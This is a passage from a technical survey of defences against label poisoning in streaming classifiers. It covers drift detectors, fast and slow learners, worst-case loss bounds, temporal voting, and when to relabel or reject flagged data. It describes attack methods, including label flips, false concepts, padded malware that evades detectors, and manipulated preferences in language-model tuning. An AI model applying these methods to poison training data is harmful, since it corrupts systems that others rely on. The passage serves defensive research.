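$$\frac12\sum_i g_i\,(v_i-\tilde{v}_i)^2$$

where $v_i$ and $\tilde{v}_i$ are two versions of feature $i$, one of which may contain noise. With $g_i=1$, the term penalises any difference between them. With $g_i=0$, the network treats the feature as corrupted and drops the penalty. The gates apply only to features, and a pure label flip leaves the features intact, so this protection should matter less against label poisoning.

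### How well the detector did

Korycki and Krawczyk used six artificial streams of 1 to 3 million examples each, with sudden, gradual or incremental drift, and six real data sets of 2.3 to 9.6 million examples each. The real data included network attacks, sensor readings, protein structures and particle physics. They paired every detector with an adaptive Hoeffding tree as the classifier and tuned each detector separately on each stream.

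The instance-based attacks changed only labels, replacing 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of them with a randomly chosen wrong class. The concept-based attacks injected 10, 30, 50, 70 or 100 artificial concepts of 250 examples each. A program generated these examples, so the second test did not isolate the effect of false labels. Neither test included an attacker who watched the detector or chose which labels to flip to evade it.

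To compare detectors, they proposed a measure called Relative Loss of Robustness. If $M_0$ is accuracy on the clean stream and $M_l$ is accuracy at poisoning level $l$, then

$$RLR_l=\frac{M_0-M_l}{M_0}$$

A fall in accuracy from 90% to 72% gives a loss of 0.20. The researchers combine the losses at all five levels into one number, using weights that an operator can adjust to emphasise strong attacks.

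The published results don't fit this definition. A loss should be low for a good detector, but the tables rank the highest values best. The formula for the combined number also uses weights that add up to 1 and then divides by the number of levels, so with five levels it could never exceed 0.2, yet the tables contain values up to 0.95. The values probably show the share of clean accuracy that remained. Averaged over the 12 streams, they are:

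| Detector | What it monitors | Random flips | False concepts | Random flips, few labels | False concepts, few labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDDM | Distance between errors | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| ECDD | A moving average that favours recent results | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| FHDDM | Share of correct predictions in a short window | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| RDDM | As DDM, but discards old examples | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
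| WSTD | Difference between an old and a new window | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| RRBM-DD | Trend in reconstruction error | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 |

In the last two columns, the system received labels for only 5% to 30% of the examples. The researchers chose these examples at random, repeating the selection ten times for each of six label budgets. The labels came from the poisoned stream, so the test doesn't measure how well the detectors work with a few trusted labels. RRBM-DD did best on every stream in all four comparisons, and its performance fell less than its rivals' when labels were scarce. Korycki and Krawczyk found every detector's performance acceptable when 5% or 10% of labels were flipped at random. At higher levels the rivals began to fail, often approaching the accuracy of random guessing.

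Removing the protections shows which one matters for each attack. These averages combine the tests with full and scarce labels:

| Version | Random flips | False concepts |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Robust gradient only | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Robust energy function only | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.76 | 0.70 |

The energy function helped less than the robust gradient against random label flips, as expected from the position of the gates. With neither protection, the network did about as well as the ordinary detectors, so most of its advantage over them came from the protections.

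The results for false concepts are difficult to explain. Even 100 concepts amount to only 25,000 examples, or 0.26% of the protein data. If the tables show retained accuracy, EDDM kept 18% of its accuracy on that stream. The task has two classes, so random guessing would have kept at least half. The tree would have had to misclassify most of the stream after an attack on a tiny part of it. Korycki and Krawczyk suggest that the false concepts took over the tree's updates, but it isn't clear why this effect would last through millions of clean examples.

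The main results also measure the tree's accuracy, not how many alarms were false or how long real changes went undetected. An adaptive Hoeffding tree also monitors its own nodes for change, so its accuracy doesn't depend only on the external detector. The ranking is good evidence that RRBM-DD helped against random flips, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

### What evidence could separate the two cases

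Korycki and Krawczyk's method relies mainly on whether a change persists. An operator could apply the same idea directly by waiting three days before accepting the new smartwatch labels. The delay would leave 180 listings misfiled if the change is real, but an attacker would have to keep up the attack for three days. Korycki and Krawczyk tested persistence only indirectly, with false concepts that each lasted 250 examples.

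Comparing labels from independent sources would provide stronger evidence. After a real change, staff, sellers and buyers should all start calling smartwatches electronics, whereas an attacker who controls only the sellers' accounts can change only the sellers' labels. The comparison fails if the sources copy one another, and it may raise a false alarm if they adopt the new rule on different days.

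*BRFID* (2026) gives some evidence for comparing sources, though not from a stream with drift. In this study of federated intrusion detection, one of three participants flipped training labels. When it flipped 60% of its labels, its own model's accuracy fell by 15.63 percentage points. As a possible defence, the researchers propose that a server compare the participants' models on a shared held-out set. They argue that this would identify the attacker once at least 40% of labels were flipped. In a stream, the held-out set would need up-to-date labels, or the first honest participant to learn a new pattern could look like the attacker.

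Changes in the features can help identify a genuine change when the items themselves change. If smartwatch listings suddenly have new descriptions and prices, someone who can alter only labels did not cause that. But unchanged features are not evidence of an attack, because a genuine change, such as the marketplace's new rule, can leave the features as they were. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) notes that in network traffic, too, a change can make the decision boundary wrong without altering the distribution of the data.

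Feature monitors also raise many false alarms even without an attacker. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days, if the days are independent. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by 30, brings that chance below 5%, but the data must then shift about 1.6 times as far to trigger an alarm. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) found the same trade-off in simulations of 30-day monitoring. The population stability index, a common measure, gave frequent false alarms with batches of fewer than about 200 examples.

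An attacker may also target the feature monitor. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) attacked two malware drift detectors together with their classifiers. CADE measures how far a file lies from the centre of each class, relative to that class's typical distance. Transcendent checks how unusual a file is compared with the training files of each class. The defender can inspect only the most drifted files, usually 500, so malware succeeds only if the classifier labels it harmless and it stays off that list.

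For the poisoning test, the attacker added a hidden pattern to harmless programs, and the defender retrained on those that had drifted most. Some attacks that worked on the classifier worked poorly on the detectors. The files came from stored collections and their labels were always correct, so the results don't show what false labels would do. Flipping a file's label wouldn't immediately change its drift score, which depends on features, but after retraining the flip could move the class centres used for later files.

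The operator could settle the smartwatch case quickly with a few trusted labels. Suppose an annotator who knows the current rule is right 95% of the time. The operator asks about five smartwatches and accepts the change if at least three answers are "electronics". This gives the right decision about 99.9% of the time, whether the new labels are genuine or false. The operator has to ask about the affected listings, though, because five chosen at random from the day's 1,000 would include a smartwatch only about a quarter of the time.

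The trusted labels also have to be recent, because last month's would make every genuine new label look false. None of these recent studies tested whether fresh trusted labels can distinguish a label attack from real drift. Yang, Lie and Papernot come closest, because their defender inspects the files that have drifted most, but they assume the attacker can't get a false label into the training set.

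### Why the stream alone can't identify a patient attacker

Suppose an attacker labels every smartwatch as electronics, indefinitely, and nothing else in the stream changes. The defender would receive exactly the same data if the marketplace had decided to classify smartwatches as electronics. Any defence that uses only the stream must therefore accept the new labels with the same probability, $a$, in both cases. It wrongly refuses them after a real change with probability $1-a$ and wrongly accepts them under attack with probability $a$. These error rates add up to 1, so no such defence can tell the two cases apart better than a coin toss. More data doesn't help, because the two streams remain identical however long the defender waits.

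An attacker can imitate a small change in the data by altering few labels. If the change affects 6% of examples, the attacker has to alter 6% of the labels. An attacker who can alter only labels can't imitate a change in the features, but doesn't need to if the genuine change would affect only labels.

Limiting the attacker's share of the labels can help distinguish poisoning from a genuine change. If the attacker can alter at most 20 labels a day and all 60 smartwatch listings that day are labelled as electronics, at least 40 of those labels are genuine. But if only 20 have the new label, they could all be false or the start of a gradual change. In a category with 15 listings a day, the same limit gives no protection, because the attacker can change every label.

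Information from outside the stream can also settle whether a shift is genuine. The marketplace can check whether it changed its own rules. Spammers and malware authors don't announce their changes, so a defender may have to rely on how often past shifts were genuine and how often they were attacks. If nine in ten were genuine, accepting the next one seems reasonable, unless accepting a false one would do more than nine times as much harm as refusing a real one. Attackers who learn of this policy can attack more often, and then the old proportions no longer apply. Collinge and colleagues avoid an all-or-nothing choice by pairing a fast learner with a slow one.

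## Limiting the damage without judging each label

Some defences learn from every arriving example without deciding whether its label is false, but limit how much any one example or short run of examples can change the predictions. They can't mistakenly change a correct label to a wrong one, but they reduce the influence of clean examples as well as poisoned ones.

### A fast learner and a slow one

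Collinge and colleagues, who also proposed skipping labels with a probability below 0.1, train two classifiers on the same stream with different learning rates. The system mixes their predictions:

$$f(x) = \lambda f_1(x) + (1-\lambda) f_2(x)$$

Here $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the class probabilities from the fast and slow classifiers. At each update, the system also adjusts the weight $\lambda$ by gradient descent, to reduce the mixture's loss $L$ on a separate validation set:

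$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t - \gamma\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \lambda}$$

where $\gamma$ sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose an attack has pushed the fast classifier's probability for the correct class down to 0.1, while the slow one still gives 0.9. With $\lambda = 0.92$ the mixture gives the correct class 0.16, and with $\lambda = 0.08$ it gives 0.84.

Collinge and colleagues tested this on the MNIST digits using two logistic regressions with learning rates of 0.1 and 0.0001. After 10,000 training examples, an attacker began supplying 17% of the stream, using images altered to raise the overall error. As in their test of the rejection rule, the attacker didn't flip labels and the stream came from a stored collection. The validation set held 200 clean images.

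The researchers confined $\lambda$ to the range from 0.08 to 0.92 so that it could respond quickly when conditions changed. It was 0.92 before the attack, gradually fell to 0.08 during the attack, and returned to 0.92 once the fast classifier had recovered. Because these values are the limits of the range, they show which classifier did better on the validation set, but not by how much. The researchers reported the error only as a graph, in which the mixture's error rose much less than the fast classifier's.

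A validation set of 200 images can reveal a large attack like this one, but not a subtle one. If a classifier's true error is 12%, its measured error on 200 images will typically be off by about two percentage points. The set has only about 20 images of each digit, so an attack on one class could easily go unnoticed.

The validation set also has to be clean and up to date. Collinge and colleagues mention using a rolling window of recent training examples instead. During an attack, that window would contain poisoned examples, which the fast classifier fits better, so $\lambda$ could move in the wrong direction. If the clean set is outdated, the slow classifier would look better after a genuine change because it still follows the old rule.

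### Why a lasting attack defeats the slow learner

A slow learner resists short bursts of poison, but a lasting attack eventually moves it just as far as a fast one. Suppose each learner estimates the average of the arriving values with the update

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_t + \eta z_t$$

The true average is 0, and an attacker supplies 10% of the values, all equal to 3. Both estimates then move towards 0.3, the average of everything that arrives. The expected estimates after different numbers of updates are:

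| Updates under attack | Fast learner, rate 0.1 | Slow learner, rate 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.16 | 0.0002 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.003 |
| 6,931 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 50,000 | 0.30 | 0.298 |

After 100 updates under attack, the system can still fall back on the slow learner. After 50,000, both learners' estimates are wrong by about the same amount, so no value of $\lambda$ helps. Once the attack stops, the fast learner needs about seven clean updates to undo half of the damage, while the slow learner needs 6,931.

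Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved a related limit for learners that penalise movement away from their previous weights. The data arrive as a sequence of whole tasks instead of single examples. In the linear part of the analysis, the attacker changes the labels, which are numbers, but not the features.

If the attacker can poison a constant share of the tasks and shift their labels in a consistent direction, then on some problems no choice of penalty guarantees that the model approaches the truth, even when the size of each attack is limited. Hu and Duan explain that the defender can't distinguish the shift from a legitimate change, so a penalty strong enough to block the attack would also block real learning.

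Hu and Duan could guarantee convergence in two easier cases. If the attacker poisons only a fixed number of tasks, however severely, a detector can discard the suspicious ones. If the attacker poisons many tasks but adds only limited noise that averages out to zero, they adjust the penalty separately for different directions in the weights instead of using a detector. This prevents the attacker from doing most of the damage through one sensitive direction. In a simplified setting, they proved that the remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of tasks. An attacker who flips every label the same way doesn't fit this second case, because the errors don't average out.

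### A bound on what an adaptive attacker can achieve

Bose and colleagues study how much long-run harm an attacker can do if the attack never stops. In their coin-toss model, the attacker supplies each arriving example with probability $p$, after seeing the current weights.

This makes learning a Markov decision process, a random process that the attacker steers by choosing an action at each step. The state is the current weight vector $\theta$, and the action is the poisoned example $z^{\text{adv}}$. The next state $\theta'$ is random because the learner may receive a clean example instead. The attacker's reward is the loss $\ell(\theta)$, and the attacker tries to maximize its average over time.

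Finding the best attack would mean considering every possible set of weights. Bose and colleagues avoid this by calculating an upper limit. Choose any function $V$ that assigns a number to each set of weights. Then every attack satisfies

$$\text{average loss} \;\le\; \max_{\theta,\,z^{\text{adv}}}\Big(\ell(\theta) + \mathbb{E}[V(\theta')] - V(\theta)\Big)$$

This is because the distribution of the weights no longer changes from one step to the next once the process has settled into a steady state. The average change in $V$ is then zero, so the average loss equals the average of the loss plus the change in $V$, which can't exceed the maximum of that sum.

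Every $V$ gives a valid bound, but some bounds are much tighter than others. A good $V$ is high where the loss is high and tends to fall when clean examples pull the weights back, and this fall offsets the high loss in the formula. Finding the best $V$ is the dual of the attacker's problem, with a minimum over all functions $V$ in place of a maximum over all attacks. Under suitable conditions, the minimum equals the maximum. Bose and colleagues search only among quadratic functions, which keeps the calculation manageable but can loosen the bound.

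### The bound in one dimension

Take the running average again, with a true mean of 0 and clean values with a variance of 1. The attacker may choose any value up to a distance $R$ from the mean, and the loss is $\theta^2$. With $V(\theta) = A\theta^2$, the attacker's best choice is always at distance $R$. If the attacker pushes upwards, the expression inside the maximum becomes

$$\theta^2 - A\eta(2-\eta)\,\theta^2 + 2A\eta(1-\eta)pR\,\theta + A\eta^2\big(pR^2 + 1 - p\big)$$

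For a large enough $A$, this has a finite maximum over $\theta$. Choosing the $A$ that makes the maximum as small as possible gives the bound

$$\Big(u+\sqrt{u^2+v}\Big)^2, \qquad u=\frac{(1-\eta)\,pR}{2-\eta}, \qquad v=\frac{\eta\,(pR^2+1-p)}{2-\eta}$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $R = 3$, the average losses are:

| Learning rate | No attack | Attacker always sends 3 | Bound for any attack |
|---|---|---|---|
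| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.180 | 0.231 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.099 | 0.106 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.091 | 0.092 |

The effect of the worst possible attack lies between the values in the last two columns. At a learning rate of 0.001 those values are nearly equal, so no adaptive attack can do much better than sending the same value every time.

A lower learning rate reduces the random movement of the estimate, but it can't bring the loss under attack below 0.09, the square of the lasting shift $pR = 0.3$. To lower that minimum, the defender has to limit the attacker's share $p$ or the range of accepted values. Halving $p$ to 5% would reduce the minimum to 0.0225.

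### Choosing regularisation or noise

Bose and colleagues choose a learner's settings by minimising the loss on clean data plus $\kappa$ times the bound, averaged over several related datasets. A larger $\kappa$ gives more weight to protection and less to performance without an attack.

One such setting is the strength $\sigma$ of regularisation, which pulls the weights towards zero. In the running average, if the true mean is $\mu$ and the learning rate is very low, the largest lasting error that the attacker can cause is

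$$\frac{pR+\sigma|\mu|}{1+\sigma}$$

Without regularisation, this is 0.3 for any $\mu$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, it falls to 0.2 if the true mean is 0 but rises to 0.53 if it is 1. Regularisation therefore helps here only if the true mean is within 0.3 of zero. A defender who doesn't know the mean in advance has to use related datasets to judge whether that is likely.

The other setting is the amount of random noise added to each update. At a learning rate of 0.1, adding noise with a variance of 1 to each arriving value raises the bound from 0.231 to 0.304. Noise can only increase the bound in Bose and colleagues' general formula for mean estimation. Yet in their simulation with 20 dimensions, learners with carefully shaped noise had much lower errors under attack than learners without it. The bound doesn't explain this improvement, but the noise may have disrupted the simulated attack without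 weakening the worst possible attack.

The selection rule also leaves out drift. It assumes the clean distribution never changes, and measures only the long-run average. In the example, it would always favour the lowest learning rate, because it includes no penalty for adapting late to a genuine change.

### Tests on classifiers

Bose and colleagues also derived bounds for a linear classifier with two classes. They used the hinge loss, which is zero when an example is on the correct side of the boundary by a wide enough margin and grows steadily otherwise. A misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so a bound of 0.2 on the average loss guarantees an error rate of at most 20%. A bound of 1 or more guarantees nothing about the error rate.

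They tested pairs of classes from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, after reducing each image to 30 features with a pretrained network. They chose the learning rate and regularisation using other pairs from the same dataset. For telling 1 from 7, for example, they used 4 and 9, 5 and 8, 3 and 8, and 0 and 6. The streams came from stored images, with poisoning levels between 1% and 5%.

Two of the simulated attackers crafted harmful features using the model's gradients, one in a single large step and the other in several small ones. A third picked an arbitrary example and flipped its label. At every poisoning level, even the most damaging of the three attacks caused a lower loss than the bound allowed. The results appear only as graphs of the most damaging attack, so they don't show how much harm label flips did alone. The bound covers label flips because the attacker may use any example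 whose feature vector is within the permitted length, and flipping a label doesn't lengthen that vector.

In another test, a linear model learned to predict human ratings of a language model's answers. Poorly chosen settings gave high bounds and made the model more vulnerable to the simulated attacks. This suggests that the bound can help identify risky settings before deployment.

The general formula applies to any learner, but Bose and colleagues can calculate it efficiently only for mean estimation and linear classifiers. Even for a linear classifier, a dataset of 1,000 examples with 30 features leads to an optimisation problem with more than 120,000 variables. Bose and colleagues leave neural networks to future work.

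Exact guarantees can be hard to compute even for simple models. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who changes labels in a fixed dataset to change how one chosen test point is classified. They proved that measuring a dataset's exact robustness to this attack is NP-complete for linear classifiers, so no known method is fast in every case. Instead, they calculated upper and lower limits on the robustness.

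Guarantees for larger models tend to be narrower. *Tuning without Peeking* (2025) gives one for a method that adjusts language models to user preferences after their main training. The guarantee limits the probability that a few manipulated preferences in each round change the final model at all. To have a significant effect, an attacker must control a number of preferences that grows with the square root of the number of users. With 100 times as many users, the attacker needs ten times as many preferences, which is a smaller share of the total.

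*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) gives models trained by gradient descent worst-case guarantees against an attacker who knows everything about the training process. It suggests combining this approach with aggregation, in which several models trained on different data vote on each prediction.

### Voting among models from different periods

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, divide the data by time. They place no limit on how many examples the attacker can add, remove or change, but they assume that the attacker can't forge timestamps. They measure an attack in two ways:

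- Earliness is the time from the first poisoned example to the end of data collection.
- Duration is the time from the first poisoned example to the last.

If an attacker poisons data from March to May and the operator trains the latest model at the end of August, the earliness is six months and the duration is three.

The defence trains a new model in each period, using data from only the last $n$ periods. It keeps the latest $k$ models and predicts the class that gets the most votes. An attack that began eight months ago can affect only the eight latest monthly models. If the defence keeps 24 models, the other 16 are unaffected. Suppose 13 of those vote for the correct class and three for a rival. Even if the attacker controls all eight affected models, the rival gets at most 11 votes, so the prediction can't change.

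For attacks of limited duration, the number of affected models also depends on $n$, because each month's data helps train $n$ models. An attack lasting $\tau$ months can affect up to $\tau+n-1$ of them. If all 24 models agree before the attack, the prediction is safe as long as no more than 11 are affected. The defence can guarantee the prediction against an 11-month attack when $n=1$, but only against a six-month attack when $n=6$. When $n=12$, a one-month attack can force a tie.

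An operator can check these conditions for each prediction by counting votes. The count shows how early, at a minimum, an attack must have started and how long it must have lasted to change the prediction. The check doesn't require clean training data. If labels arrive late, the operator should date each example by when its label arrived. Otherwise, an attacker who falsifies labels in June on items from March could affect older models than the guarantee allows for.

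Wang and Feizi tested the method on about 192,000 *HuffPost* headlines in 41 categories, published between February 2012 and December 2017. The headlines came from a stored dataset, but the researchers processed them in publication order and updated the system monthly, so the data included real drift. They trained a linear classifier for each period on features from a pretrained language model. The test covered 91,329 headlines from the last 35 months.

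The best single model, trained on the latest month, was 54.1% accurate. Training on the latest 12 months lowered this slightly to 53.2%, but the effect varied widely between categories. Accuracy on world news fell from 59.0% to 25.6%, while accuracy on college news rose from 42.3% to 57.3%.

Twenty-four models voting together, each trained on one month of data, were only slightly less accurate than the best single model. Wang and Feizi could guarantee a sizeable share of the correct predictions against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. They calculated these guarantees from the votes, without simulating an attack. The guarantees cover label flips because changing a label amounts to removing one example and adding another.

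Bose and colleagues don't count Wang and Feizi's guarantee as protection against an adaptive attacker, because Wang and Feizi describe an attacker who alters a stored dataset once, without reacting to the learner. But Wang and Feizi's theorems cover every possible change to the data within the time limit, including any that an attacker would choose after watching the models, provided that the clean data would have been the same without the attack. This condition can fail when users respond to the classifier's mistakes, as they do when they report spam. Bose and colleagues also bound the average loss under an endless attack, while Wang and Feizi protect individual predictions from a temporary one.

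Voting also delays genuine changes. If the online marketplace that reclassified its smartwatches kept 24 models, each trained on one day's listings, a majority would have learned the new rule only after 13 days. An attacker who kept supplying false labels for 13 days would also control a majority of the models.

### Choosing between them

*Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* presents FLORAL, a method that flips labels during training to make a support vector machine less sensitive to false labels in a fixed dataset. Nwokoye and colleagues also flipped labels in the adversarial training they tried on streaming trees. After an attacker had flipped 25% of the labels in a synthetic dataset, choosing points far from the decision boundary, FLORAL reached a final accuracy of 76.8%, compared with 71.7% for an ordinary support vector machine. However, FLORAL needs repeated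 passes over the data.

The three approaches designed for data that arrive over time have quite different requirements:

| | Two-speed learner | Bound on long-run loss | Voting across periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted data | A clean, current validation set | Clean data from related tasks | None, but timestamps must be reliable |
| Computing cost | Two models and a validation check at each update | A large optimisation in advance, then almost nothing | One new model per period and $k$ votes per prediction |
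| Adaptation to real change | Fast while the fast learner dominates | Depends on the chosen settings, often slow | Slow, because about half the models must learn the change |
| Guarantee | None | Average loss under any attack at poisoning level $p$ | Single predictions under any attack within the time limit |

Voting can require little extra computation. An operator who already retrains every month can keep the old models, and if they share a feature extractor, only the small final classifiers have to run $k$ times. The two-speed learner also requires little computation, but it keeps needing new trusted labels when the data drift.

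The guarantees protect against different attackers. The bound on long-run loss still applies when an attacker poisons 2% of the stream for years, although the poison will eventually reach every model in the vote. An attacker who controls every label for one month exceeds any small value of $p$ but affects only one of 24 monthly models.

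## When correction helps and when it harms, by poisoning level

A defence that relabels everything it flags repairs some poisoned labels and spoils some clean ones. With two classes, the wrong labels that remain are the poisoned ones it missed and the clean ones it changed. As a share of all examples, they make up

$$q = p(1-r) + (1-p)f$$

where $p$ is the poisoning level, $r$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. Relabelling reduces the number of wrong labels only if $q$ is below $p$, which means

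$$p > \frac{f}{r+f}$$

The right-hand side is the break-even level. If the defence flags 80% of poisoned examples and 5% of clean ones, the break-even level is 0.05/0.85, or 5.9%. Below that, relabelling adds more errors than it removes.

Rejection removes the flagged examples, so the share of wrong labels has to be measured among those that remain:

$$\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r)+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

This is below $p$ whenever $r$ is greater than $f$, so any filter that does better than chance makes the remaining data cleaner. The table uses the same two rates, and in every row rejection also discards 5% of the clean data:

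| Poisoning level | Wrong after relabelling | Wrong among examples kept after rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 0% |
| 1% | 5.2% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 6.5% | 2.3% |
| 30% | 9.5% | 8.3% |

At low poisoning levels, the break-even point depends much more on the false-alarm rate $f$ than on the detection rate $r$. Halving $f$ from 5% to 2.5% lowers the break-even point from 5.9% to 3.0%, while raising $r$ from 0.8 to 0.95 lowers it only to 5.0%.

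An operator can apply the rule without knowing $p$, $r$ or $f$ by having an annotator check a random sample of the flagged examples. Relabelling breaks even when exactly half of the flagged examples are poisoned. If 70 out of 100 sampled examples have false labels, relabelling the rest should help, but if only 30 do, it would do harm.

### Rejecting or relabelling

The share of wrong labels makes rejection look better at every level in the table, but it ignores the examples that rejection throws away. A rough way to include them is to ask how many clean examples the remaining data is worth. For a linear classifier, random flips at rate $q$ shrink the weights by a factor of $1-2q$, while the random error in the weights stays about the same. If there are many features and each is only weakly related to the label, $n$ examples are therefore worth about $n(1-2q)^2$ clean ones. For 1,000 arriving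 examples and the same two rates, this gives:

| Poisoning level | No defence | Rejection | Relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 960 | 935 | 805 |
| 10% | 640 | 797 | 757 |
| 30% | 160 | 505 | 656 |

On this measure, doing nothing is best below a poisoning level of about 2%, rejection is best between 2% and 14%, and relabelling is best above 14%. At 30%, rejection discards so many examples that relabelling does better despite leaving slightly more errors. The calculation assumes that the remaining errors are random. If an attacker has chosen the flips that survive, or if the false corrections are concentrated in one class, the boundaries will differ.

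With more than two classes, the defence must also choose the correct new label for each poisoned example it flags. If it does so for a share $c$ of them, the break-even poisoning level rises to $f/(rc+f)$, which is 8.2% for $c=0.7$ and the same two rates.

*Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2025) describes a defence that combines the two actions. It sorts each vehicle's training samples into two clusters, then removes a suspicious sample or flips its label, depending on the detection confidence. The attacker had poisoned 443 of 1,582 samples (28%), a large enough share for flipping to make sense. The vehicles trained in rounds on stored samples, not on a stream.

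### Matching the threshold to the poisoning level

Relabelling an example reduces the expected number of errors only if its label is more likely to be false than true. At a poisoning level of 1%, clean examples outnumber poisoned ones 99 to 1, so the defence should relabel an example only if its score is at least 99 times as common among poisoned examples as among clean ones. At 10% the required ratio is 9, and at 30% it is 2.3.

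Suppose that the scores of clean and poisoned examples follow two normal curves with the same spread, placed so that a threshold flagging 5% of clean examples catches 80% of poisoned ones. The best threshold for relabelling at each level then gives:

| Poisoning level | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Wrong labels, best threshold | Wrong labels, fixed 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.27 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 5.2% |
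| 10% | 0.64 | 1.7% | 5.1% | 6.5% |
| 30% | 0.82 | 5.7% | 9.5% | 9.5% |

A threshold that is nearly ideal at 30% poisoning multiplies the errors by five at 1%. Even the best threshold helps very little at 1%, because it has to be so strict that it misses nearly three quarters of the flips. Setting the threshold also requires an estimate of $p$, and an attacker can change $p$ at any time.

Experiments on fixed datasets with random noise support the same conclusion. *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise* (2024) compared removing suspicious examples with relabelling them. With 30% of labels changed to one particular wrong class, both methods greatly reduced the error. But about 40% of the flagged examples were actually clean, and it usually worked best to remove or relabel fewer examples than were actually mislabelled. The last examples to cross a loose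 threshold are the most likely to be clean. Relabelling also led to more examples being flagged, possibly because the changed labels altered the model's predictions for the others.

When nearly all labels are wrong, a strict confidence threshold can leave too little data. *Reliable Label Correction is a Good Booster* (2022) replaced 90% of the labels in stored image collections at random. A threshold of 0.95 produced a perfectly relabelled set, but it contained fewer than 500 images, about 1% of the data. Lowering the threshold improved the result up to a point, even though it let in some wrong labels.

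### Why both rates get worse as poisoning rises

The break-even formula treats $r$ and $f$ as constants, but most defences check labels against a model, neighbours or class averages that the same attacker may have poisoned. The ten-neighbour vote, for example, corrected 93% of random flips at a poisoning level of 10% but only 38% at 30%.

The slab filter, which measures how far an example lies from its class average along the line between the two averages, deteriorates in a similar way. Suppose two equally common classes have averages 2.8 standard deviations apart. With the true averages, a threshold that flags 5% of clean examples catches 80% of flips. If the defender has to estimate the averages from a stream with random flips, each estimate moves towards the other class. Even if the defender adjusts the threshold so that it still flags 5% of clean examples, the filter catches only 69%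 of flips at 10% poisoning and 30% of flips at 30% poisoning. Relabelling the flagged examples then leaves 7.6% and 25% of labels wrong, compared with 6.5% and 9.5% using the true averages. Without the adjustment, the filter catches almost no flips at 30% poisoning.

Thresholds that follow the data can fail even more completely. *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in detecting dishonest vehicles in a road network, where attackers corrupt trust scores instead of class labels. The researchers recalculated the detection threshold every round from the current scores, using statistics meant to resist extreme values. When attackers were numerous, they lowered the typical score and widened the spread until the threshold fell below the attackers' own scores. In the worst setting, the F1 score was 0.077, compared with 0.716 for a fixed threshold.

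How well correction works depends on the type of label error as well as the number of errors. *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) measured the share of labels in fixed datasets that were still wrong after correction. Two existing methods left about 10% wrong when every wrong class was equally likely. They left 23% to 28% wrong when some classes were more likely to be confused, or when the errors depended on each example's features. These errors weren't chosen to do harm, so an attacker who chose them deliberately could probably cause more labels to stay wrong after correction.

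The poisoning level can also depend on the defence. In a game-theoretic analysis of their relabelling defence for vehicles, Sagduyu and colleagues found that a more effective defence makes an attack less likely. But if the defence keeps relabelling after the attackers have left, the poisoning level is zero and every label it changes is a false correction.

### Where the wrong labels are

A count of wrong labels treats them all alike, although some do far more harm than others. Suppose 1,000 examples arrive, 900 harmless and 100 malicious, and an attacker relabels 60 of the malicious ones as harmless. A defence with $r=0.8$ and $f=0.05$ then relabels everything it flags:

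| | Malicious examples with wrong labels | Harmless examples with wrong labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before relabelling | 60 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 60 |
| After relabelling | 14 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 59 |

The total barely changes because the poisoning level is almost exactly at break-even. But before relabelling, most malicious examples were labelled "harmless", so a classifier would probably have learned to let them through. Afterwards, most labels in each class are correct.

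Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings as cars. These flips were only 0.5% of the dataset, far below a break-even of 5.9%, so a defender who went by the count would leave the labels alone, even though all the flips fell on one rare class. A defence with the same two rates would repair about 38 of them but spoil about 5% of the clean labels. Doubling the number of flips didn't make Dahme's attack any more successful.

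False corrections can also be concentrated, because a defence tends to repeat its mistakes on similar examples. They can therefore do more harm than the same number of random flips. If 40 of the 1,000 examples belong to a new malware family that the defence mistakes for harmless software, it may relabel all 40, leaving the classifier no correct labels from which to learn about the family. Those 40 are only 4% of the stream, and a false-alarm rate of 5% would not look alarming. Randomly flipping 4% of all labels would leave about 96% of the family's labels correct.

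### The malware pipeline

Dolejš and colleagues tested a filter and found that rejection and relabelling can give very different results at realistic poisoning rates. The attackers padded malware and got it labelled as harmless, using a substitute model to find additions that would evade detection. The experiment used 12,500 stored files, not a live stream.

When the same modified files entered the training data with correct labels, the detector's performance stayed stable. The false labels were therefore responsible for the harm, which makes the study more relevant to label poisoning than its crafted files might suggest. This table shows the undefended detector with no attack, with the most harmful attack and with the most heavily modified files:

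| Additions to each malware file | Poisoning level | Malware detected | False alarms on harmless files | Area under ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 94.7% | 3.2% | 0.992 |
| 2 to its list of imported functions | 2.85% | 86.0% | 0.9% | 0.992 |
| 8 to that list and 8 blocks of harmless data | 6.73% | 93.1% | 2.0% | 0.992 |

The smaller attack did much more damage. Dolejš and colleagues suggest that lightly modified malware lies closer to the detector's decision boundary.

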